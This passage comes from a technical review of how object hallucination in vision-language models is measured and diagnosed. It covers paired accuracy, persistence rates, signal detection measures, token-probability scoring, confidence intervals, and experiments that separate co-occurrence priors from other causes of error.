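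Ordinary accuracy on the same pairs is 50% plus half the fall in the yes rate, which is 72.2% for this model. When Ignorance is close to zero, a one-point drop in accuracy therefore means a two-point drop in paired accuracy. If both scores cover the same questions, this explains why Moon and colleagues saw Shikra's True Understanding fall about twice as fast as its accuracy in crowded scenes.

### What guessing scores

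Answering by coin flip puts about 25% of the pairs in each of the four groups, so it gives a paired accuracy of about 25%. LLaVA-1.5-13B (24.3%), mPLUG-Owl2 (24.6%) and InstructBLIP-13B (11.1%) score lower than this on BEAF, as does InstructBLIP-13B on ROHE (9.25%).

This doesn't mean that those models recognise objects less well than a coin. More generally, a model that ignores the image and says "yes" with probability p has a paired accuracy of p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The table gives the expected scores for several ways of guessing:

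| Way of answering | Paired accuracy (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) | Persistence rate (%) | Fall in yes rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | 50 | 66.7 | 100 | 0 |
| "Yes" 90% of the time, at random | 9 | 50 | 64.3 | 90 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Always "no" | 0 | 50 | 0 | – | 0 |

Ordinary accuracy and the fall in the yes rate are the only measures that give every guesser the same score. Guessing by coin flip gives a yes rate of 50% both before and after the edit, whereas LLaVA-1.5-13B's yes rate fell from 96.4% to 72.2%. The model responded to the removals, but its paired accuracy stayed low because it started so close to always answering "yes". Readers therefore need both yes rates to interpret paired accuracy.

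The chance level also depends on the question. If an editor pastes a monitor onto an empty desk and the question is about a keyboard, the right answer is "no" before and after the edit, so a model that always answers "no" has a paired accuracy of 100%. Averaging this score with the one for removed objects would reward models for avoiding "yes". For the keyboard question, it is better to count changes from "no" to "yes", which are new hallucinations, separately from changes from "yes" to "no", which are corrections. The first count minus the second, divided by the number of pairs, is the rise in the yes rate.

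### The persistence rate

The persistence rate is the share of the objects affirmed before removal that the model still affirms afterwards. It can be calculated from ROHE's two published scores, since the affirmed objects that don't count towards paired accuracy are the ones that persisted. For LLaVA-1.5-7B:

(99.82 − 39.21) ÷ 99.82 = 60.7%

On BEAF, the same model's rate is 61.3 ÷ 93.9, or 65.3%.

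Unlike paired accuracy, this rate doesn't count omissions as failures. Suppose model A reports 90 of 100 objects in the original photographs and still reports 45 of them after they are removed, while model B reports 50 and still reports 5. Both have a paired accuracy of 45%, but A's persistence rate is 50% and B's is 10%. A hallucinates far more, while B misses half the objects in the original photographs.

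Model B's 10% persistence rate may make it look better than it is, because the 50 objects it affirmed are probably the most conspicuous ones, and their absence may also be easier to notice. A fairer comparison uses only the pairs in which both models affirmed the object before removal. The yes rate before removal should always be reported with the persistence rate, because a model that affirms very few objects can get a low persistence rate from a handful of easy pairs.

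### Sensitivity and response bias

A model may report an erased keyboard because it can't distinguish a desk with a keyboard from one without, or because it can but needs very little evidence to say "yes". Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that each image gives the model some amount of evidence for the object, and that the model says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Images with the object give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary enough that some images without the object give more evidence than some images with it.

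*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the two standard measures for language models. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, and a negative value means that the model leans towards "yes". If H is the yes rate when the object is present and F the yes rate when it is absent, then:

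- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution falls. For the invented set, H is 0.80 and F is 0.35, so z(H) is 0.84 and z(F) is −0.39. This gives a d′ of 1.23 and a c of −0.23. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used these measures on VLMs' answers about whether two photographs show the same animal, because accuracy alone doesn't separate the ability to tell animals apart from a preference for one answer.

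The same formulas can be applied to the yes rates that Moon and colleagues report for removed objects:

| Model | Paired accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 52.7 | 1.47 | −0.26 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 33.5 | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32.6 | 1.26 | −0.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 24.6 | 1.25 | −1.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 24.3 | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 11.1 | 0.67 | −1.36 |

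The two LLaVA models have almost the same sensitivity, although the smaller one scores eight points higher on paired accuracy. By this calculation, the larger model is about as good at distinguishing the images but is more biased toward answering "yes". InstructBLIP-7B has slightly higher paired accuracy than LLaVA-1.5-7B but clearly lower sensitivity. Shikra scores highest on both measures.

Bias doesn't explain every poor result from a larger model. On the patched photographs of Li, Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2-VL-2B answered "yes" for 88.4% of the present objects and 5.8% of the covered ones, compared with 94.6% and 35.8% for Qwen2-VL-72B. These rates give a d′ of 2.77 for the small model and 1.97 for the large one, so the larger model distinguished the images less well. It also leaned more towards "yes", with a criterion of −0.62 compared with 0.19 for the small model.

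The two measures are also useful for judging methods that claim to reduce hallucination. *CAST* (2026) reports the following counts for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's popular questions, before and after applying such a method:

| | Present objects affirmed (of 1,500) | Absent objects affirmed (of 1,500) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,360 | 274 | 2.23 | −0.21 |
| With CAST | 1,277 | 120 | 2.45 | 0.18 |

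Much of the drop in hallucinations came from a shift in the model's threshold toward "no", which also caused 83 more omissions. But the model also got better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. It correctly answered "yes" for 1,277 present objects, whereas a threshold shift alone would have left about 1,190 when it cut false "yes" answers to 120.

A negative criterion doesn't identify the cause of the bias, because a model can have one whether it says "yes" to everything or only to objects that suit the scene. The criterion also depends on both the model and its prompt, as *Represented but misread* (2026) found for language models.

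Sensitivity becomes unreliable when a model answers "yes" for nearly every present object, as most models did in ROHE. If H is exactly 1, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of questions, but the result depends on the size of the test. The corrected z(H) is 2.58 for 100 hits out of 100 and 3.29 for 1,000 out of 1,000. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reported a related problem. Its models had hit rates close to 1, so differences in d′ reflected only their false-alarm rates, and neither d′ nor c could separate sensitivity from bias. When hit rates are this high, the plain yes rates are easier to interpret.

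The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally with and without the object. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption on language models and found that it held for none of them. A small difference in d′ between two models with very different criteria, such as Shikra and LLaVA-1.5-7B, is therefore weak evidence that one is more sensitive.

### When the probability of "yes" says more than the word

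Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 when the keyboard is on the desk and 0.55 after it is removed. It answers "yes" both times, and so does a second model whose probability stays at 0.99. The four-way table puts both models in the same group, although only the first model's probability changed after the edit.

The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Always choosing the more likely of the two words amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) show that this threshold can work very badly. They asked MedGemma-27B, a medical VLM, whether chest X-rays were free of abnormal findings, and it answered "no" for every image. Yet a randomly chosen normal X-ray had a higher "yes" score than a randomly chosen abnormal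 one about 92% of the time. With a threshold of 0.005, which they chose on a separate set of images, the model correctly classified 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones.

The best threshold also varied with the finding, from 0.072 for fluid around the lungs to 0.899 for medical devices. A VLM may also need different thresholds for keyboards and traffic lights, so a builder who uses thresholds should set one for each object class, using photographs outside the test. The model's original answer still matters because users see it, and if it reports an erased keyboard, the model has hallucinated regardless of its second-choice answer.

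Scores based on token probabilities can depend on which tokens are compared, because a model's vocabulary contains several tokens for "yes", with and without a capital letter or a leading space. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) compared two ways of scoring the same answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first used a "yes" token and a "no" token that the model never produced in 9,000 answers. On the adversarial questions, it gave an F1 of 76.08 and a yes rate of 76.0%, because it counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". The second included the tokens that the model did produce, and gave an F1 of 82.21 and a yes rate of 45.2%.

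Jayakumar and Thilak recommend looking up the right tokens in each model's own vocabulary and recording the first token of every answer. They use the highest-scoring form of each word, which reproduces the answer the model would give. *CLOSE* (2026) instead adds up the probabilities of all the forms, which suits a continuous score. For Qwen3-VL-8B, *CLOSE* also had to calculate with extra decimal precision because many probabilities otherwise rounded to exactly 1. Log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), help because they spread out values near 1. For example, a fall in probability from 0.9999 to 0.99 is a fall in log-odds from 9.2 to 4.6.

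This method requires token probabilities, which closed models may not provide. It also doesn't work directly for a model that reasons before it answers, because the first token isn't the answer. Asking the same question several times and recording the share of "yes" answers is a slower substitute.

### Counting any wrong answer as a failure

Some tests ask several questions about each edited image and count the whole case as a hallucination if any answer is wrong. If a model gets each question wrong 30% of the time and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer among n questions is 1 − 0.7ⁿ:

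| Questions per case | Cases with at least one wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 83.2 |
| 10 | 97.2 |

The model is equally reliable in every row. In practice, answers about the same image tend to be right or wrong together, which lowers the rate. If all ten answers were always right or wrong together, the rate would still be 30%. Interpreting such a rate requires knowing how many questions were asked and how closely the answers are related.

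AutoHallusion counts failures this way, so the same arithmetic can be tried on its results. GPT-4V-Turbo answered 66.0% of the questions in the final benchmark correctly, an error rate of 34%. At that rate, eight independent questions per case would produce at least one error in 96.4% of cases. Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 96.0% for this model with foreign objects in generated scenes. The expected number of questions before the first error would be 2.9, and they report an average of 2.5 across their test cases.

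This shows only that a success rate above 95% is possible when a model answers two-thirds of the questions correctly. It doesn't show that the number of questions produced AutoHallusion's rates. AutoHallusion's questions about one case are related to each other, and the benchmark includes cases that Wu and colleagues selected by hand.

Paired accuracy has the opposite effect, since it requires two right answers. This requirement is justified because the right answers are opposites, so a model that always gives the same answer fails every pair. If ten right answers in a row were required, a model with 70% accuracy would score 2.8%, which would be as misleading as the 97.2%.

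### How uncertain the scores are

BEAF's 26,118 image-question pairs come from 500 photographs. If a photograph is dark or cluttered, many of the answers about it and its edited copies may be wrong for the same reason. These answers therefore contain less information than the same number of answers about separate photographs.

If BEAF's 1,727 edited images each supply one independent pair, the standard error of LLaVA-1.5-7B's 32.6% paired accuracy is √(0.326 × 0.674 ÷ 1,727), or 1.1 points. If all the pairs from one photograph succeed or fail together, there are in effect only 500 observations, and the standard error is 2.1 points. The true standard error should lie between these, which puts the 95% interval between ±2.2 and ±4.1 points.

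Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the same problem in language tests that ask several questions about one passage. On one of them, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. For scores that are ratios, such as the persistence rate, the simplest solution is a bootstrap that resamples whole groups, which the software package *evalci* (2026) also uses. For a test with 500 photographs, it works like this:

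1. Draw 500 photographs at random, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all the edited copies and answers that belong to each drawn photograph, as many times as it was drawn.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two models, one should use the same photographs for both in each draw and calculate the difference between their scores. Miller explains that models tend to do poorly on the same questions, so the difference is usually less uncertain than two separate intervals would suggest.

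Comparisons before and after an insertion depend mainly on the answers that changed. Suppose an editor pastes monitors into photographs of 100 different desks, and the model's answer about a keyboard changes from "no" to "yes" on 12 of them and from "yes" to "no" on 4. The yes rate has risen by 8 points, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. One hundred pairs are therefore too few to be confident of a rise this small.

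Small tests of unedited photographs have the same weakness. *To See or To Please* (2026) measures susceptibility to co-occurrence by subtracting the yes rate on POPE's random questions from the yes rate on its adversarial ones. Each set has 200 questions, so the 4-point difference the paper reports for Phi-3.5-Vision amounts to eight yes answers.

Randomness in a model's choice of words adds another source of error. POPE's random and popular sets contain the same 1,500 questions about present objects, yet the original LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,340 "yes" answers to them in one of *CAST*'s tables and 1,360 in the other. Random sampling may explain the difference. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question or using the answer probabilities. He advises against reducing the randomness just to make scores steadier, because that changes the behaviour being measured.

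### What to report

The four counts matter most, because readers can calculate every score based on the words from them. A useful minimum is:

- the number of original photographs, edited images and questions
- the counts of yes-no, yes-yes, no-no and no-yes answers, separately for each type of edit and question, with unclear answers listed apart
- the yes rates before and after the edit
- for removed objects, paired accuracy and the persistence rate
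- 95% intervals from resampling whole photographs
- the exact question, the setting for randomness, and whether the answers come from the text or from token probabilities
- the change in the log-odds of "yes", if the model provides token probabilities

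## Telling co-occurrence from other causes of the same error

If a model still reports a keyboard after an editor has erased it from a photo, the error alone doesn't show what caused it. The model may have inferred the keyboard from the monitor. It may also say "yes" to nearly everything, respond to a trace of the edit, get too little detail to tell that the keyboard is gone, or remember the original photo from training. These causes would lead to different answers when the question or the picture changes, so a few extra comparisons can separate them.

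### Five causes and what they predict

| Cause of the "yes" | Prediction | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence prior | "Yes" becomes rarer when the monitor goes too, and is more common for pairs with a high lift | Remove the context object as well, and compare removed objects with high and low lift |
| General habit of saying "yes" | The model reports unrelated absent objects about as often as removed ones | Ask about an unrelated absent object, such as an umbrella |
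| Traces of the edit | Inpainting raises the yes rate even on a desk that never had a keyboard | Make a control edit on such a desk |
| Encoder that misses small things | Errors fall when the same scene is larger or sharper | Use a larger object or a higher resolution, with the monitor still in view |
| Memory of the training image | Errors are more common on edited training images than on edited unseen ones | Repeat the test on new photographs |

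Removing the context object is the most direct test of co-occurrence because it takes away the supposed cause. BEAF's grid has no version with both the keyboard and the monitor removed, so anyone building this test has to add one. The test also needs a control version that keeps the monitor but removes the keyboard and an unrelated object. If removing the monitor has only a small effect, co-occurrence could still be the cause, because the mouse and the desk may also lead the model to report a keyboard.

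Some models shrink every image to a fixed size, so a larger file gives them no more detail. To test whether poor detail caused the error, the builder has to crop closer instead. But a tight crop of the bare desk also removes the monitor, so either change could explain a correct "no". *DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of crop that could separate these explanations. One keeps the object and its immediate neighbours, and the other shows only the object. The paper applies the crops to out-of-place objects that are present, to see whether a model that missed one can recognise it in a closer view. For a removed keyboard, a correct answer on a crop that still includes the monitor would point to poor detail. If only the crop without the monitor helps, the monitor is the likelier cause.

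*DO-Bench* also has a score called PriorRobust, which depends on pressure from the user, although its name suggests a measure of co-occurrence. When an object is present, the strongest prompt begins with the user claiming to be certain that it is absent. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored higher than the 7B version at recognising cropped objects (78.3% against 67.9%) but lower on PriorRobust (14.0% against 21.8%). This suggests that the 13B model yields more easily to a false claim, but doesn't show that it associates monitors with keyboards more strongly.

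### An invented result

Suppose a builder has 200 COCO photographs of desks with a keyboard, a monitor, a potted plant and a water bottle. The builder also has 200 photographs of desks with a monitor that never had a keyboard, and takes 200 new photographs of desks like those in the first set. The model gives these answers:

| Picture | Object in the question | Yes rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Keyboard | 96 |
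| Keyboard removed | Keyboard | 40 |
| Keyboard removed | Umbrella | 4 |
| Desk that never had a keyboard | Keyboard | 30 |
| The same desk with an empty patch inpainted | Keyboard | 33 |
| Keyboard removed from a new photograph | Keyboard | 39 |
| Keyboard removed, at twice the resolution | Keyboard | 28 |
| Keyboard and potted plant removed | Keyboard | 38 |
| Keyboard and monitor removed | Keyboard | 14 |
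| Water bottle removed | Water bottle | 9 |

A general habit of saying "yes" explains little of the 40% rate, since the rate for umbrellas is 4%. Memory doesn't explain the 40% either, as the rate is almost the same on new photographs.

The model reported a keyboard on 30% of the desks that never had one, so traces can't have caused those answers. Inpainting an empty patch raised the rate by three points to 33%, a difference of six answers that may be due to chance. The remaining seven points, from 33% to 40%, could come from traces that only a real keyboard leaves, such as its shadow, or from other differences between the two sets of desks.

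The monitor had the largest effect. Erasing it along with the keyboard lowered the yes rate by 26 points, whereas erasing the plant lowered it by two, so roughly 24 points are due to the monitor itself. The water bottle result is consistent with this explanation. The bottle is only weakly associated with monitors, and the model reported it after removal in only 9% of cases, though a single object is weak evidence.

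Doubling the resolution lowered the rate by 12 points with the monitor still in view. These 12 points can't simply be added to the monitor's 24, because some errors may depend on both causes. Removing the monitor from the sharper pictures would show how much the two causes overlap. If that lowered the rate from 28% to 12%, the monitor's effect would be 16 points in the sharper pictures, compared with 24 to 26 in the others. The best explanation would then be a co-occurrence prior that has more influence when the model can't see the desk clearly. The 14% that remains without a monitor could come from the mouse, the desk or something the builder hasn't tested.

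### Memory of the training image

The patched photographs of Li, Zhou and colleagues form a benchmark called POPEv2. They come from COCO's 2017 training set, which many developers have used to train VLMs, so the models were probably trained on the originals. The object under the black rectangle takes up 5% to 25% of the picture. When several objects qualified, the researchers chose the one whose class was rarest in the set so far. People then checked that the object was no longer visible.

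| Model | Present objects affirmed (%) | Covered objects reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 94.4 | 49.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B | 89.8 | 47.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8 | 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 94.4 | 34.2 |
| InternVL2-4B | 89.4 | 35.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8 | 35.8 |
| InternVL2-26B | 87.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2 | 22.2 |
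| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6 | 35.8 |

The models could make these errors because they remember the photographs, because they have learned to associate laptops with desks, or because they are guessing what lies behind the rectangle. To isolate the effect of training, Li, Zhou and colleagues made a second set in the same way from COCO's 2017 validation images, which LLaVA-1.5 hadn't seen. LLaVA-1.5's F1 was higher on this set, and they conclude that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training.

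This is the right comparison for the question, but it covers only one model, and the text gives the direction of the difference but not its size. The two sets also contain different photographs and objects. F1 reflects both hallucinations and omissions, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that the model reported fewer covered objects.

He and colleagues chose the 2017 validation images for ROHE to avoid photographs from the models' training. After the edits, LLaVA-1.5-7B still reported 61% of the objects it had affirmed before. In POPEv2 it reported 51% of covered objects. The edits are too different to compare these figures directly, but the ROHE result shows that the error is common even when the model has no memory of the image.

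Another result from Li, Zhou and colleagues also counts against literal memory. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe photographs from its training data. The training descriptions contained almost no hallucinated objects, but the new ones contained many. If the model were reproducing memorized descriptions, the new ones should have been accurate too. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to patterns in the data, which is closer to a co-occurrence prior than to memory of one picture.

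### Language model or image encoder?

Researchers disagree about which part of a VLM causes these errors. Yang and colleagues mainly attribute them to the language model dominating the image encoder. *NoLan* (2026) takes a similar view. It tested LLaVA-1.5's image encoder on POPE questions for which the full model had hallucinated an object. The encoder alone classified the object as present or absent with high accuracy, so the information must have been lost or overridden later in the model. But these were POPE's random questions, where the absent object may have nothing to do with the scene. It is easier to recognise that a street contains no elephant than that a desk contains no keyboard.

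Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for the error inside LLaVA-1.5-7B with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on a network's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Collect 7,000 COCO photographs, half of them with a dog, and ask the model of each one whether there is a dog in the image.
2. Train separate probes to detect a dog from the vectors at different stages: the image encoder's output, the visual tokens, and layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model.
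3. Test the probes on 177 other photographs in which a black rectangle covers the dog.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of the model's own answers.

The probes' accuracy on vectors from the image fell from 100% at the early stages to 94.92% deep in the language model, but the model's own answers were right only 80.79% of the time. Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bias lies mainly in the language modelling head, the last layer, which turns an internal vector into scores for possible next words.

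The gap is real, but it doesn't locate the fault that precisely. The probe averages vectors over many positions, while the head uses the vector at the last position in the text, so information about the dog could be present in the average without reaching the position from which the model answers. The right answer was "no" for all 177 test images, so a probe biased towards "no" would look better than it was. The result also may not hold for keyboards or handbags, because dogs are an easy case. LLaVA-1.5-7B was right about 81% of the covered dogs but only 49% of all the covered objects in POPEv2.

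Li, Zhou and colleagues also examined the scores that the head gives to absent objects while the model writes a description. In a picture with a remote control, a bed and a person, "TV" and "laptop" scored higher than objects that rarely appear with a remote. A co-occurrence prior would produce this pattern, but an earlier layer could have introduced the association, because the head's scores depend on the vectors it receives.

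Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*, also used a probe but found signs of the error at an earlier stage. Their paper introduces COAD, a method that gives a VLM an object detector's results while it generates text. They trained a probe to estimate the probability of each object class from LLaVA's vectors at every token. For a photograph of a skateboarder with no benches, the probe already estimated a high probability of a bench at some of the visual tokens, before LLaVA had generated any text. LLaVA then described two benches. Tan and colleagues infer that the error may begin when the model processes the image.

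This is a single illustrated case. The probe's training labels also came from LLaVA's own descriptions, not from what was in the photographs, so the probe learned to predict which objects LLaVA would mention. If LLaVA often mentions benches when it describes skate parks, the probe could learn to predict "bench" from the skate park alone. The vectors came from all the layers of the language model, so a high value at a visual token doesn't necessarily mean that the error came from the image encoder.

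The two probing results are compatible, because the vectors for a photograph may contain both enough information to show that there is no bench and features of the skate park that make the model likely to mention one.

In *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (International Conference on Computer Vision, 2025), Che, Liu and colleagues intervened on the visual tokens instead of only reading them. LLaVA-1.5 represents an image as 576 visual tokens, and their method, EAZY, finds those that received the most attention when the model wrote an object's name. In the middle layers, this attention falls largely on the object itself if the object is real, but on something related if it is hallucinated, such as a baseball when the model reports a baseball glove that isn't there.

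Che and colleagues took 200 COCO photographs that reliably led to hallucinations, replaced the most attended image tokens with zeros, and asked for new descriptions. Zeroing five tokens for each hallucinated object removed 74% of these objects from the descriptions. Zeroing eight tokens per object, about 1.5% of the image, removed roughly 80% of the hallucinated objects but only about 10% of the real ones.

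The baseball example resembles the removal of a context object, and the result is what a co-occurrence prior predicts. But in another of their examples, LLaVA reported apples and oranges at a fruit stand that had neither, and zeroing three tokens removed both from the description. The tokens came from a patch of papaya, and when Che and colleagues translated the tokens' internal vectors into words, they got "apple" and "orange", so the model had probably mistaken one fruit for another. The 74% may therefore include errors caused by visual resemblance as well as co-occurrence, and someone would have to sort the cases to find the share due to co-occurrence. Zeroing the same number of tokens elsewhere in the image would be a useful control, because a weakly supported object might drop out of a description after any disturbance.

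EAZY doesn't settle which component causes the error. Deleting the same small areas from the original image, the encoder's output or the language model's input worked almost equally well, reducing the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object from 49.6% to between 38.8% and 40.4%. Che and colleagues infer that the bias comes from the image itself and has little to do with modules such as the encoder. But if the baseball prompts the error, removing it at any of these points should prevent the error, whichever component made the association. EAZY's advantage nearly disappeared on POPE's yes-or-no questions, where its accuracy was 84.97%, compared with 84.88% for the best competing method.

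Changing the encoder is a more direct test of its role. *Beyond Language Priors* (2026) fitted LLaVA-1.5-7B with different encoders and measured its accuracy on POPE, which was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one. Better visual information clearly helps, as ROHE's results for higher-resolution models also suggest. But POPE accuracy also counts omissions as errors, so the four-point difference doesn't measure co-occurrence errors.

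Adding a second encoder didn't help in either of two tests with edited images. LLaVA-1.5-MoF-13B combines the usual CLIP encoder with DINOv2. On ROHE, its paired accuracy was 27.40%, compared with 27.53% for plain LLaVA-1.5-13B. On POPEv2, it reported slightly fewer objects that had been covered up, but it also reported fewer of the objects that were present.

Other results suggest that the language model contributes to these errors. Qwen2-VL models with larger language models reported more of the covered objects in POPEv2. InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT showed no such trend, so size alone doesn't explain the errors. Among the Qwen and InternVL models that Zhou and colleagues tested with direct answers, Qwen3.5-27B was the best at counting crowded objects (69.3%) and at finding differences between two images (79.9%), but it did much worse than Qwen3-VL-32B on questions about removed objects. Poor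 vision doesn't explain that gap, though some of it may come from the leading questions in the removal task.

*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a hallucination pathway in five VLMs with different designs. It notes that the computations involved may span both the visual representations and the language model, which suggests that looking for a single faulty component may be a mistake. Suppressing the pathway's components cut hallucinations by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. The experiment used POPE's adversarial questions, which favour common objects, so the pathway may carry a general expectation that common objects are present as well as associations between specific objects.

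The evidence fits a model whose answers depend on the relative strength of an expectation and the visual information from the image. A better encoder strengthens the visual information, and a change to the language model can alter the influence of the expectation, so either can reduce the same error. To measure each contribution, a researcher would need to combine several encoders with several language models, train every combination on the same data, and remove the monitor as well as the keyboard in each test.

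### What retraining reveals

If a particular kind of training removes an error, that is a clue to the error's cause. He et al. compared four methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which included VCD, EOS and ordinary DPO. VCD, a form of contrastive decoding, compares the model's answer with its answer to a distorted copy of the image to reduce the influence of language priors. EOS trains the model to end its descriptions sooner. Ordinary DPO compares two responses to the same image.

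The fourth method, oDPO, is their own. It keeps the response the same and changes the image. Suppose a training conversation says that the cat in a picture is grey. oDPO removes the cat, the most frequently mentioned object, and trains the model to find the response more likely with the original image than with the edited one:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y | x, v) ÷ π₀(y | x, v)] − β log[π(y | x, v′) ÷ π₀(y | x, v′)])

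The question is x, the response is y, the original image is v and the edited image is v′. The model in training is π, and π₀ is a fixed copy from before training. The parameter β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Another term keeps the response likely for the original image. The training set had about 19,000 examples.

| Method | Present objects affirmed (%) | Paired accuracy on ROHE (%) | Affirmed objects still reported after removal (%) |
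|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.82 | 39.21 | 61 |
| VCD | 96.18 | 37.46 | 61 |
| EOS | 99.80 | 38.24 | 62 |
| DPO | 99.89 | 38.94 | 61 |
| oDPO | 98.49 | 61.65 | 37 |

VCD's failure suggests that a language prior in the narrow sense isn't the main cause. VCD's correction, like CF-VQA's subtraction, leaves the monitor's influence in place. Li, Zhou and colleagues found a similar result in POPEv2, where VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's false "yes" answers only from 51.0% to 50.8%.

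The comparison with ordinary DPO is the most informative because He and colleagues used the same training data and settings for both. The difference in results therefore comes from what the model had to compare. Both images in an oDPO pair contain the cat's usual surroundings, so the model can't use the surroundings to tell which image suits the response and has to use something that differs between the two.

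The model could be responding to the cat's removal or to the inpainting. He and colleagues name only LaMa as a removal tool, so the training and test images probably contain similar traces, and they acknowledge that it may leave unrealistic artefacts. A model could learn to answer "no" whenever it detects LaMa's texture. The 98.49% for present objects doesn't rule this out, because none of the original images were inpainted. A control edit that inpaints an empty patch of floor and leaves the cat in place would separate the two explanations. A model that had learned to detect absence should still report the cat, while one that had learned to detect inpainting would start to miss it.

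Gains on unedited photographs are the best available evidence that oDPO taught more than this:

| Test on unedited images | Original model | DPO | oDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: descriptions with a hallucinated object (%) | 53.3 | 50.7 | 34.3 |
| AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination (%) | 35.6 | 38.5 | 25.1 |
| AMBER: objects in the image that the descriptions mention (%) | 51.8 | 54.1 | 53.4 |
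| AMBER: accuracy on yes-or-no questions (%) | 71.5 | 70.7 | 80.2 |
| MME-Hall: score out of 800 | 648.3 | 641.7 | 653.3 |

These photographs contain no inpainting to detect. The model also mentioned slightly more of the objects that were present, so it didn't reduce hallucinations simply by naming fewer things. oDPO therefore probably taught the model to rely more on visual evidence. These results don't show how much of the 22-point gain on ROHE came from that, and the small change on MME-Hall is a reason for caution.

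A third possibility is that oDPO mainly made the model more likely to answer "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B was so biased towards "yes" before training that a shift towards "no" could prevent many hallucinations while causing few omissions. The signal detection formulas give a sensitivity of about 2.6 before oDPO and 2.5 after it, so a change of threshold could explain the whole gain on ROHE. These values are uncertain because the model affirmed nearly every present object, but results for LLaVA-1.6-13B also suggest a shift towards "no". oDPO raised that model's paired accuracy from 55.89% to 63.06% but lowered the share of present objects it affirmed from 98.46% to 90.75%. Its descriptions on AMBER also covered fewer objects after training (59.0%, down from 62.0%). Asking about unrelated absent objects before and after training would help to show how general the shift was.

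oDPO helped proportionally less where co-occurrence should be strongest. It reduced the share of failed pairs by 30% for appliances, which usually belong to a kitchen (from 87.5% to 61.4%), and by 48% for animals (from 25.4% to 13.2%). If it had worked mainly by weakening associations with the scene, we would expect the larger reduction for appliances. Yang and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence of a scene effect, because images that had misled the model worked better for training than images with randomly masked objects.

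Li, Zhou and colleagues' method, Obliviate, avoids the problem of inpainting because it uses no edited images. It has the model describe photographs from its training data, finds the phrases that mention hallucinated objects, and makes those phrases less likely. It changes only the language modelling head, about 2% of the model's parameters. On POPEv2, it reduced the share of covered objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B identified as present from 51.0% to 15.8%.

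The model can't have learned to recognise black rectangles from this training, so the gain must come from something more general. Much of it again looks like a greater readiness to answer "no". The published scores imply that the model affirmed about 82% of present objects after training, down from 95.4%. Sensitivity rose only from about 1.7 to 1.9, while the criterion moved from −0.86 to roughly zero. Changing the head can produce such a shift wherever the original error arose, so Obliviate's success doesn't confirm that the head caused the error.
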